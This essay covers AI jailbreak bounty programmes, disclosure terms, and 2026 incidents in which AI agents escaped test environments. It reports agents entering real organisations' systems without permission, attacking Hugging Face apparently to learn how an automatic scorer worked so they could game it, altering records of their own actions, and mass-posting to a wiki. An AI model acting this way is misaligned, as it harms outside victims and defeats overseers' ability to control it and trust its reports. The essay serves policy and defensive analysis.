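Payment for jailbreaks is recent. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that in August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic was about to test one with HackerOne. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an open challenge that Anthropic held later. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with a protected model, and one team passed every level with a universal jailbreak. Four teams shared $55,000, so Anthropic got a lot of testing for about 18 cents a chat, and most participants earned nothing.

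Top rewards have since risen. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a bounty of up to $25,000. The company's current biological-risk programme, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. In July OpenAI (2026) made its biological-risk bounty permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000.

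OpenAI's other two programmes are open to the public. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026. The newer safety bounty covers misuse of OpenAI's products that might not count as a security vulnerability. Its top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

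| Programme | Scope | Pay | Secrecy and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Conventional security flaws | Yes | Secret until fixed, then published on an agreed date |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 | Launch announcement gives no terms |
| OpenAI biological-risk bounty | Universal jailbreaks, by application | $50,000; less for partial success | Non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
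| Anthropic security bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure; no jailbreaks | Yes | Publication after written confirmation |
| Anthropic biological-risk bounty | Universal jailbreaks, by application | Up to $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement; consent needed even after a fix |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, open to anyone | None | No agreement to sign; publication once timing is coordinated |

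The rules for conventional flaws look most like coordinated disclosure, but they have no firm deadline. OpenAI (2025) asks finders to keep details private while it works on a fix, and agrees a publication date afterwards. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it. It sets deadlines for other suppliers, but none for flaws that outsiders find in its own software.

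Other large developers offer less for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from their disclosure programmes, which concentrate on traditional security issues such as stolen company data and access to other people's accounts. SpaceXAI asks people to email model problems to its safety team. Google's AI bounty pays up to $20,000, but not for jailbreaks, and people who use Google's feedback forms cannot track their reports. Microsoft's 2024 rules covered a prompt injection only if it exposed another user's privileged information.

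A finder's options therefore depend heavily on which model she tests. A universal biological jailbreak that worked on GPT-5.6 could earn her $50,000 if OpenAI accepted her application, but one that worked only on a SpaceXAI model would earn nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that personal contacts inside a company were sometimes the only way to draw attention to a report, so a finder without contacts may be unable to get hers noticed.

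### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

Participants in Anthropic's biological-risk programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it. They need express permission to disclose jailbreaks, including ones Anthropic has fixed, as well as the test questions, the models tested, details of the filters and the names of other participants. Anthropic may publish or share anything they submit. OpenAI's agreement covers prompts, model outputs, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

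Their main objection is that, unlike an ordinary embargo, this secrecy has no end date. A developer that is slow to fix jailbreaks therefore risks no embarrassment, and customers and governments can't find out how many were reported to it or how long it took to fix them.

The agreements can also leave other developers' users exposed, because they don't clearly let a finder warn those developers. Under Anthropic's security bounty, researchers are explicitly free to report similar flaws to other companies, but the company's biological-risk rules contain no such assurance. Anthropic could give permission or warn the other developer itself, but the finder can't require it to do either.

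They also argue that secrecy deters capable people. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign a secrecy agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", perhaps without being paid. Before the AI programmes began, legal scholars had described similar agreements eroding disclosure norms in ordinary software bounties. The evidence from AI is thinner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite mostly critical comments about OpenAI's bounty from the technology forum Hacker News, where people with complaints are more likely to post.

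These terms still give researchers reasons not to take part. A researcher who spends 200 hours on a $50,000 challenge, with a 10% chance of success, can expect to earn an average of $25 an hour. An academic might accept that rate if she could publish a paper afterwards, but the terms don't guarantee that she can. Other researchers may prefer to post a jailbreak publicly and take the credit. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

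Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may also avoid acknowledging reports for fear of liability, because a record that a developer knew about a danger could help people sue it for negligence. As a sign of this concern, they mention OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, which the company later stopped supporting. The episode shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but not that any company has ignored a report for that reason. Understaffed safety teams could also explain the lack of response.

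There is a good case for keeping some of the material secret for a long time. Instructions for producing a pathogen stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak that revealed them, and the same jailbreak may also work on other models. Anthropic gives participants a set of harmful biological questions, and publishing them would show malicious people what to ask and make the test less useful. A signed agreement gives the company a legal remedy if this material leaks, whereas an informal embargo relies on goodwill.

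This argument applies much less to the fact that a jailbreak existed or to how long the fix took. Publishing the dates of the report and the fix would help customers compare developers and would give an attacker very little. The current agreements treat this information the same way as the prompt.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. Descriptions of methods would be the difficult cases. "The filter missed requests spread over several messages" might be a harmless summary for one model and a usable hint for another, so somebody other than the developer should be able to settle disagreements, and the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want could fill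 that role.

Anthropic's open cyber programme suggests that companies can accept looser terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that the company opened it because of government pressure over Fable 5, and that the severity of the risk doesn't explain why the biological programme is so much stricter. They may be right about the motive, since the programme appeared when Fable 5 returned. But no patch can make instructions for a pathogen harmless, which is a good reason to protect biological answers for longer. It doesn't explain why a finder can't reveal how long a repair took.

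### The British agencies' advice

In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) considered how far ordinary vulnerability disclosure could help with jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* introduces this joint work, which, according to Professional Security, drew partly on AISI's experience helping to judge a public competition in attacking AI agents. The agencies distinguish bounty programmes, which pay for bypasses, from disclosure programmes, which give people a way to report them.

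Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice. A programme should define its scope clearly so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders, which also saves it from paying for problems its staff could have found. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them. An identifier linked to the original chat would be especially useful for a hosted model, because staff could look up which version and settings the finder had used.

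The agencies welcomed the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic, and hoped they would encourage responsible disclosure and help keep safeguards effective after a model's release. They also warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work. If 1% of the 300,000 chats in Anthropic's challenge had each led to a report, handling them at 20 minutes each would have taken 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work, not including fixes.

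A programme doesn't make a model safer by itself. The agencies want developers to have good basic security practices before they start one, because otherwise they may mishandle the reports. A company needs people who can reproduce a bypass, engineers who can change the safeguard and a secure place to keep the dangerous details. Without these, a bounty could leave it with a growing collection of working jailbreaks that it can't fix or keep secure.

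The NCSC and AISI left several questions for further research, including what incentives participants need, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how open programmes should be. Limiting a programme to invited testers keeps the number of reports manageable. But other users also come across jailbreaks and need somewhere to report them, even if the company never intends to pay.

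## When the developer must report: incidents and legal duties

Bounty programmes deal with flaws that outsiders find and report to the developer. In 2026 several AI developers had to make reports themselves, because their own agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests. After such an event, a developer can have both a weakness to report, which can stay secret while someone fixes it, and an incident, which the victim needs to know about at once.

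The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, involved both a vulnerability and an incident. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a previously unknown weakness in another company's software. OpenAI (2026) reported the weakness privately to that company, as in ordinary coordinated disclosure. But intruders had already been in Hugging Face's systems. A victim in that position has to replace stolen credentials, preserve its logs and work out whose data the intruders saw, and these tasks get harder with time.

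A developer can notify the victim within hours and keep the details from everyone else until the victim has fixed the vulnerability.

### Hugging Face found the attack first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens. The company had informed law enforcement and was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. It could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but could not identify the model.

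OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, cites OpenAI's own report that an internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, staff found evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and the company said so publicly on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites a talk in which OpenAI staff said that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved by the time OpenAI asked it to.

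OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI had no victim at Hugging Face to notify at that stage, but it might have prevented the attack by acting on either warning.

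### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the case using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

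The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tips from the public. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admits in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* that staff checked this inbox only once a day and that it attracts hoaxes. They saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began validating the weakness the following Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September, and took the portal offline that evening. By then the portal had been online for 88 days since the breach, including 34 days since OpenAI documented it, and anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

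OpenAI's email usefully described what the agent had done, stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. But Services Australia handled it like any unverified bug report, by first checking whether the weakness existed. If OpenAI had phoned the agency's 24-hour security operations centre and said that its agent had entered the portal in June, the agency would probably have reacted faster. The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email are harder to excuse than the time it spent searching billions of runs.

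The government was slow too. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time, and criticised OpenAI's delay. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

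Before the announcement, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Since the portal was already offline, secrecy no longer protected it from other attackers. The agency was still checking its logs, which may have justified a few more days of silence. But ministers' staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

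OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future and send regular updates. Some early notices will be wrong and waste some hours of the recipient's time, but a late notice can be useless. For instance, an organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days could not have checked OpenAI's account of a breach 84 days earlier.

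### One faulty test environment, four developers

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The tests came from Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and were mistakenly connected to the live internet. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

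Anthropic therefore gave notice three days after discovery. But the earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one victim had been unaware of a breach for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published.

A developer that reports promptly may still not know everyone it has to notify. In one incident, a Claude model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. One system belonged to a security company, which Anthropic counts among the three victims. Anthropic also informed the registry, but in its account it does not mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems.

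Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the internet connection before Anthropic's review, so the review may have led Irregular to warn other developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the breaches in late July and regarded them as a single issue. The companies disclosed them separately. Meta did so in August, according to The Insider's *Gemini во время тестов взломал три компании*, and Google confirmed its case only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

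Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google's Heather Adkins says that Google made sure all three companies knew, but she does not say when it told them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it did not announce the breaches because Gemini had stopped by itself each time, so the safety checks had worked.

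That is a reason to think the breaches did little damage, but a weaker reason for Google to stay silent, because other developers were using Irregular's tests and could have had the same problem. How much this silence mattered depends on when Google found out, which it hasn't said. If it knew in May, a warning could have led Anthropic to check its tests two months earlier. If it first heard from Irregular in late July, the other developers heard at the same time, and Google's silence mainly affected the public.

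| Case | Breach | Developer learned of it | Victim learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8–13 July, mostly from the 11th | 20 July | By 16 July, through its own detection | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September, seen 11 September | 24 September |
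| Anthropic, three organisations | Earliest in April | 24 July | Notices sent 27 July; one victim not yet reached on 30 July | 30 July |
| Meta, one company | Unknown | Unknown; Irregular told Meta in late July | Unknown | August |
| Google, three companies | May | Unknown; Irregular told Google in late July | Date unknown | September |

Once Irregular had corrected its tests, these developers had no safety reason to wait for each other, unlike the suppliers in Kaminsky's DNS case. A joint announcement would still have helped the public see that one mistake had caused breaches at four companies. Anthropic's own list was incomplete, and the company later reported a fourth incident.

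### What METR and Redwood added

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack. On the same day METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the terms of their investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises over six days. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

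METR and Redwood's main contribution was a different explanation of the attack. In July OpenAI had said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce acceptable answers without solving the problems as intended. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers. If that is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

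An ordinary forensic investigation would have had difficulty establishing this. After a break-in, companies commonly hire specialists to reconstruct events from traces left on their systems. Hugging Face did so, and OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but on 16 July still couldn't name the model. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts from the attacking side, including the agents' written reasoning. The agents had altered some records of their own actions, so even this evidence needed careful checking.

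OpenAI chose the period that METR and Redwood would examine, 7 to 13 July. This covered the attack but not the warnings in May and June, or the days when OpenAI traced the attack to itself. Anyone judging whether OpenAI should have acted or reported sooner therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account, although OpenAI admits in it that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents.

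The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or reviewing the work. The developer would still decide what those researchers may see. Law enforcement has more power to obtain information. In August, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena about the attack, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

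### Misbehaviour that isn't a security breach

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

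OpenAI explained that it had handled the episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident. The cases do differ, since nobody seems to have lost data or money because of the wiki posts, but the wiki's owner still had an interest in knowing who was filling it.

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether it warrants publication. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It sets no fixed time for complex cases,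 including those that may require notice to a third party. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have belonged in this last group.

As a result, the cases that affect outsiders most have the least definite timetable. That makes some sense for publication, because the outsider may still have a vulnerability to fix. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of such cases as soon as possible. But the Medicare breach was not among the six reports, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Developers need a separate, short deadline for notifying the affected organisation. Kwon's later promise of immediate notice would provide one, if OpenAI keeps to it.

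### Reporting to regulators

OpenAI has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. According to The Next Web, after becoming aware of an event, a provider under the code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It reports to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities.

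Under those categories, a jailbreak that has harmed nobody would not normally trigger either reporting deadline. Suppose a researcher gets a model to explain how to make a poison and tells only the developer. With no serious breach or injury, the developer would have nothing to report to the AI Office. If a criminal used the same jailbreak and poisoned someone, the 15-day deadline could apply. This spares regulators many reports about trivial jailbreaks, but they might not hear about a universal jailbreak for biological weapons until somebody had used it. A rule could cover such cases by requiring developers to report jailbreaks that have not yet caused harm, but only if they exceed a stated level of severity.

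The Next Web points out that the wiki posts do not fit either category cleanly. The Medicare breach is a better candidate for the first category, although it is unclear whether a breach of an Australian website would count as serious under the European code. If it did, and OpenAI became aware of it on 12 August, the five-day reporting period would have ended on 17 August, 24 days before the company emailed Services Australia. A report to European regulators would not by itself have alerted the Australian agency to the unfixed vulnerability.

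Counting the reporting deadline from when a company learns of an incident is fair to a company that could not have known earlier, but it also gives a company with poor monitoring more time. Anthropic found incidents from as far back as April within two days of starting to look. A five-day deadline would have made no difference before July, but regular reviews of test records might have. A reporting duty would therefore work better if developers also had to search for incidents.

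Australia may write some of these duties into law. Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Its taskforce is also reviewing how agencies respond to AI-related cyber incidents. That review matters as much as any reporting deadline for developers, because an agency that checks its security inbox once a day can take up to a day to see a report that was sent on time.

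## What makes a profession, and whether security work is one

A hospital hiring a surgeon can check that she has a medical licence. A company hiring someone to attack its chatbot and report the flaws has no equivalent to check, and neither does a developer deciding which stranger's jailbreak report to read first. Making AI security a profession might help both. People in information security have debated the same step for decades, and their field is still only partly professionalised.

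### Five tests of a profession

People often call any skilled job a profession. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, use the idea more strictly. For them, professionalism means that the members of an occupation, rather than its customers or employers, control how to define, perform and judge the work. Five tests show how far an occupation has moved in that direction:

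- *Shared knowledge.* Practitioners agree on a body of knowledge, and examiners can test people on it.
- *Controlled entry.* Newcomers have to pass exams, and usually work under supervision, before they count as members.
- *Duty to the public.* If an employer's orders would endanger the public, members must put the public first.
- *Discipline.* Some body can punish misconduct and expel the worst offenders.
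- *Exclusive rights.* Only members may do certain work, such as prescribing drugs.

Doctors pass all five in most countries. Journalists in many countries pass only some, because anyone may report the news.

Sociologists disagree about whom these rules serve. One tradition, which Muzio and colleagues trace to Emile Durkheim, holds that professions restrain selfishness and that their monopolies protect the public. A later tradition treats professions as interest groups that restrict entry to raise their own pay and status. Both can be right about the same rule, since an exam that keeps incompetent testers out of security work also lets those who pass charge more.

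Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, paid more attention to the work itself. According to a 2019 review of his 1988 book (both titled *The system of professions*), he saw professions as rivals for "jurisdiction", the accepted right to deal with a kind of problem. Psychotherapists, for instance, took over some of the clergy's work. In Abbott's view, many occupations compete for jurisdiction, but only professions have abstract knowledge that lets them claim new problems. In an earlier paper, *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), he examined lawyers' complaints about unqualified people doing legal work and found that American lawyers were competing mainly with corporations, and English lawyers with the state.

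AI companies already have to decide who has jurisdiction over bad model behaviour. Google leaves jailbreaks to the staff who train its models. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and the wiki posts as misalignment. It disclosed the posts only after outsiders had found them. The decision to treat a problem as the security team's responsibility can therefore determine whether the public hears about it.

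### Certificates, titles and licences

People arguing about whether to professionalise security work often confuse credentials that do different things. *Approaches to Professionalization*, a chapter of a 2013 study by the US National Research Council, distinguishes between certificates, certifications and licences. In Britain, bodies with a royal charter also award chartered titles.

| Credential | What it shows | Can the holder lose it? | Can others do the work without it? |
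|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The holder passed a test on a particular course | No | Yes |
| Certification | The holder met an outside standard and keeps renewing it | Yes | Yes |
| Chartered title | A chartered body judged the holder competent and bound by its code | Yes | Yes, but they can't use the title |
| Licence | The government allows the holder to practise | Yes | No |

The difference between a certificate, a certification and a licence matters most when something goes wrong. A tester who leaks a client's secrets keeps her certificate and might lose her certification, but she could keep working either way unless the work required a licence and she lost it.

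An employer can turn a voluntary credential into something close to a licence by requiring it. By 2013 the US Defense Department required staff responsible for information security to hold certifications such as the CISSP, the best known in the field. People without one could still work in security, but not in those jobs.

### How information security got its credentials

Several professional organisations founded the body now called ISC2 in 1989 because employers had no common way to judge security staff. It launched the CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional) in 1994. Candidates need several years' experience and sit an exam on management and law as well as technology. Holders must keep studying and follow a code of ethics.

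Passing a broad exam is weak evidence that someone can break into a server. GIAC, an affiliate of the training company SANS, offers more practical certifications for particular jobs such as penetration testing, and some of its exams include tasks on working systems. CREST, which began in Britain in 2006, assesses testing companies as well as individuals, which is useful because a skilled tester may work for a firm that carelessly stores details of its clients' unfixed flaws. The UK Cyber Security Council has since begun awarding separate chartered titles for specialisms such as security testing.

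Information security has a fairly well-established body of shared knowledge. Academics in Britain led the compilation of a Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, and *Practical Cybersecurity Ethics* (2023) notes that the UK Cyber Security Council sorts its ethical scenarios by that document's main areas. The field has much less control over who enters it. Some speakers at the National Research Council's workshops thought certifications had helped their careers, but a few left them off their CVs because other measures, such as experience and demonstrated ability, counted for more.

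Security's codes of ethics disagree about the duty to the public, so they give members a less clear answer than a doctor or civil engineer would expect. ISC2's code lists protecting society first and tells members to resolve conflicts between its rules in the order listed. The code of the Information Systems Security Association (ISSA) warns members against conduct detrimental to employers. Suppose a bank's security manager learns that her employer is hiding a flaw that exposes customers' accounts. ISC2's code gives her a reason to speak up, but if she does, the bank could cite ISSA's wording in a complaint against her.

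ISC2 can withdraw a certification for misconduct, but the person can still work for anyone willing to hire them. Security workers also have few exclusive rights. Permission to attack a system comes from its owner, so breaking into a server without permission is the same crime whether or not the person holds a CISSP. Singapore is an exception, where selling penetration testing or outsourced security monitoring has required a licence since 2022.

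### The National Research Council's caution

The Department of Homeland Security funded the National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) to find out whether professionalisation would give the United States more and better security workers. The report drew mainly on three workshops, at which the committee heard "almost every imaginable point of view". It concluded that cybersecurity is too varied to be a single profession. The field includes support staff who reset passwords, managers who buy insurance and investigators who track foreign intelligence services, and one exam is unlikely to suit all of them.

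The committee therefore recommended considering one occupation at a time. Its final chapter, *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, set two conditions for professionalising an occupation. The occupation should have well-defined characteristics, such as stable knowledge, clear boundaries, a career ladder and agreed ethics, though it need not have all of them. There should also be credible evidence that its workforce has a deficiency that professionalisation would correct, with benefits that outweigh the drawbacks.

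The committee's leaders restated the argument for a wider audience in *Would Cybersecurity Professionalization Help Address the Cybersecurity Crisis?*, published in Communications of the ACM. They stressed that an occupation should not professionalise just because it is ready to, and that the remedy should match the deficiency. A multiple-choice exam would do little about outdated practical skills or unethical behaviour. Employers need skill-based tests and continuing education to address outdated skills, and somebody needs the power to punish people who behave unethically.

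Only digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers for use in court, had a widely accepted case for certification. The work is narrow, and the law already sets many of its procedures. Even so, two federal organisations had opposite policies. One wanted all its examiners certified so that courts would believe them. The other discouraged certification because a capable examiner might fail an exam, and an opposing lawyer could then use the failure against her.

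The committee worried mostly about who would be shut out. It compared professionalisation to a magnet, because higher status and clearer careers attract people; a funnel, because entry requirements keep some out; and a sieve, because new rules can drive away people already doing the job. A hospital employee who looks after network security alongside her medical work might have to satisfy two sets of requirements, and could reasonably drop the security work. In a field short of staff, this could leave some systems with nobody looking after them.

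Certification can also mislead employers. The committee heard that some of the most talented people were self-taught and might refuse to take an exam just to get a job. Small organisations most need credentials because they cannot judge skill themselves, which also makes them the least likely to notice when requiring one has excluded the best candidate.

The study is more useful as a list of things to check than as proof that certification does or doesn't work. It relied on testimony, and it left out the assessment of performance because nobody raised it at the workshops. Comparing similar organisations with and without certified staff would have been more useful, but hard to do. The National Research Council explains that an organisation's security also depends on its policies, how well its employees follow them and how capable its attackers are. A company with excellent staff may still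 suffer a breach if a government wants its secrets.

Spidalieri and Kern (2014) did not share the committee's caution. *Professionalizing Cybersecurity*, published a year later, offered "a path to universal standards and status", in the words of its subtitle.

### The two communities in AI security

People in AI security have come mainly from machine-learning research and information security. Machine-learning researchers had studied altered images and other ways of fooling models for years before ChatGPT. They usually publish their results as papers, and a new attack that works on many models earns them credit. Security practitioners are more used to examining one product for a customer and sending a private report. A researcher might report that a planted instruction works in 40% of test documents, while a practitioner would want to know whether it can reach the finance director's email.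 Each needs the other's answer, because the risk depends on both how often an attack works and what it can reach.

The two groups have built or adopted several shared institutions. The AI Village, a volunteer group at the DEF CON hacker convention, held a public event in 2023 where visitors tried to make several companies' models misbehave. OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of common web security risks, started a similar list for applications built on language models, and that list grew into a wider project on generative AI. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attackers' methods. NIST has published a taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by criteria such as the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. National bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI test leading models.

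These institutions give people a common vocabulary, which is a first step towards meeting the test of shared knowledge. But they don't establish who is competent, since someone can memorise every entry in ATLAS without ever having found a flaw, or discover a universal jailbreak without having heard of ATLAS.

AI security does worse on the other tests. Several organisations now sell certificates in the subject, but nobody needs one to work in it. No organisation can bar a dishonest tester from the field. There is also no code that all testers follow, so a tester has to decide on her own what to do when a secrecy agreement conflicts with public safety, for example by stopping her from warning a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model. A mature profession would have a rule for such cases, and perhaps an ethics committee she could ask.

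### Red-teaming: one name for different jobs

Confusion over "red-teaming", probably AI security's best-known activity, is the clearest sign that the field's methods are unsettled. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the idea to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, American analysts used a red team to play the Soviet Union. Information security borrowed the practice for staged attacks on an organisation. Majumdar and colleagues say that few people in AI knew of red-teaming before ChatGPT, apart from those who had worked in security or the military.

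A red team hired to attack a bank might have to reach the payment system by any agreed route, such as exploiting software, sending staff a fake email or talking its way past reception. It would also record whether the bank's defenders noticed. A red team hired to test the bank's chatbot will often just send it prompts and count the bad answers. Even if the team does this thoroughly, it could miss that the chatbot can read other customers' messages, because that weakness is in the product and not in the model.

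Majumdar and colleagues consider the narrow approach a serious mistake. They cite Feffer and colleagues, who found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red-teaming. Without agreed criteria, a developer can call almost any test red-teaming, and a customer reading "we red-teamed this model" learns very little. Most tests use only English. Testers employed by AI companies also tend to know little about law, ethics or other cultures, which limits the harms they recognise. A security engineer may notice that a chatbot has leaked a password but miss an insult that depends on local history. Testers may also suffer psychological harm from reading violent or abusive outputs all day, a hazard that a profession might be expected to manage.

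Their remedy is to red-team the whole life of a system, from the decision to build it to its retirement, with lawyers, ethicists and subject specialists as well as engineers. The team would even ask whether the problem needs AI at all. This would catch mistakes that prompting a finished model can't, but it would make red-teaming harder to turn into a profession. The National Research Council wanted clear boundaries and a stable body of knowledge, and a job that covers product strategy, privacy law and malicious prompts has neither. Narrower occupations, such as testing AI agents for prompt injection, would be easier to define and examine.

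Majumdar and colleagues think software could do much of what is now called AI red-teaming, organised around established security frameworks. Abbott's history of librarians suggests what might happen next. Cataloguing was once specialist work, but after librarians wrote detailed rules for it, lower-paid clerical staff took it over. If the same happens to routine prompting, a certificate in today's techniques could quickly lose its value, while people who can judge which tests matter would still be in demand.

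Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that cybersecurity's methods may not transfer to AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically and their effects depend on the people who use them. A penetration tester can show that a system is vulnerable by breaking in once, but a tester who gets one bad answer from a model has to work out whether it was chance. The field hasn't agreed on how many attempts are enough to tell.

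### Should AI security professionalise early?

Supporters of professionalisation can point to the risk to the public. Jailbreaks often harm outsiders, so the developer and its customers don't suffer all the consequences of poor testing. The National Research Council described a similar problem in cybersecurity, where companies buy enough security for themselves but not necessarily enough for everyone else. Professional standards don't fully solve this, because a developer can hire excellent testers and still have them do little testing. Someone would also have to require enough testing, or make the developer pay for the harm.

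The argument about buyers is more convincing. If a firm reports that it found no serious flaws in a hospital's AI assistant, the hospital can't easily tell whether the assistant is safe or the testers were poor. Careful firms may then lose work to cheaper ones that send a standard list of prompts. A credential would help the hospital if it measured skill in finding flaws. Examiners could give candidates a system with ten planted weaknesses and score how many they find and how clearly they report them. The weaknesses would have to be new each time, because once the answers were published, candidates could soon pass by learning to find only those ten.

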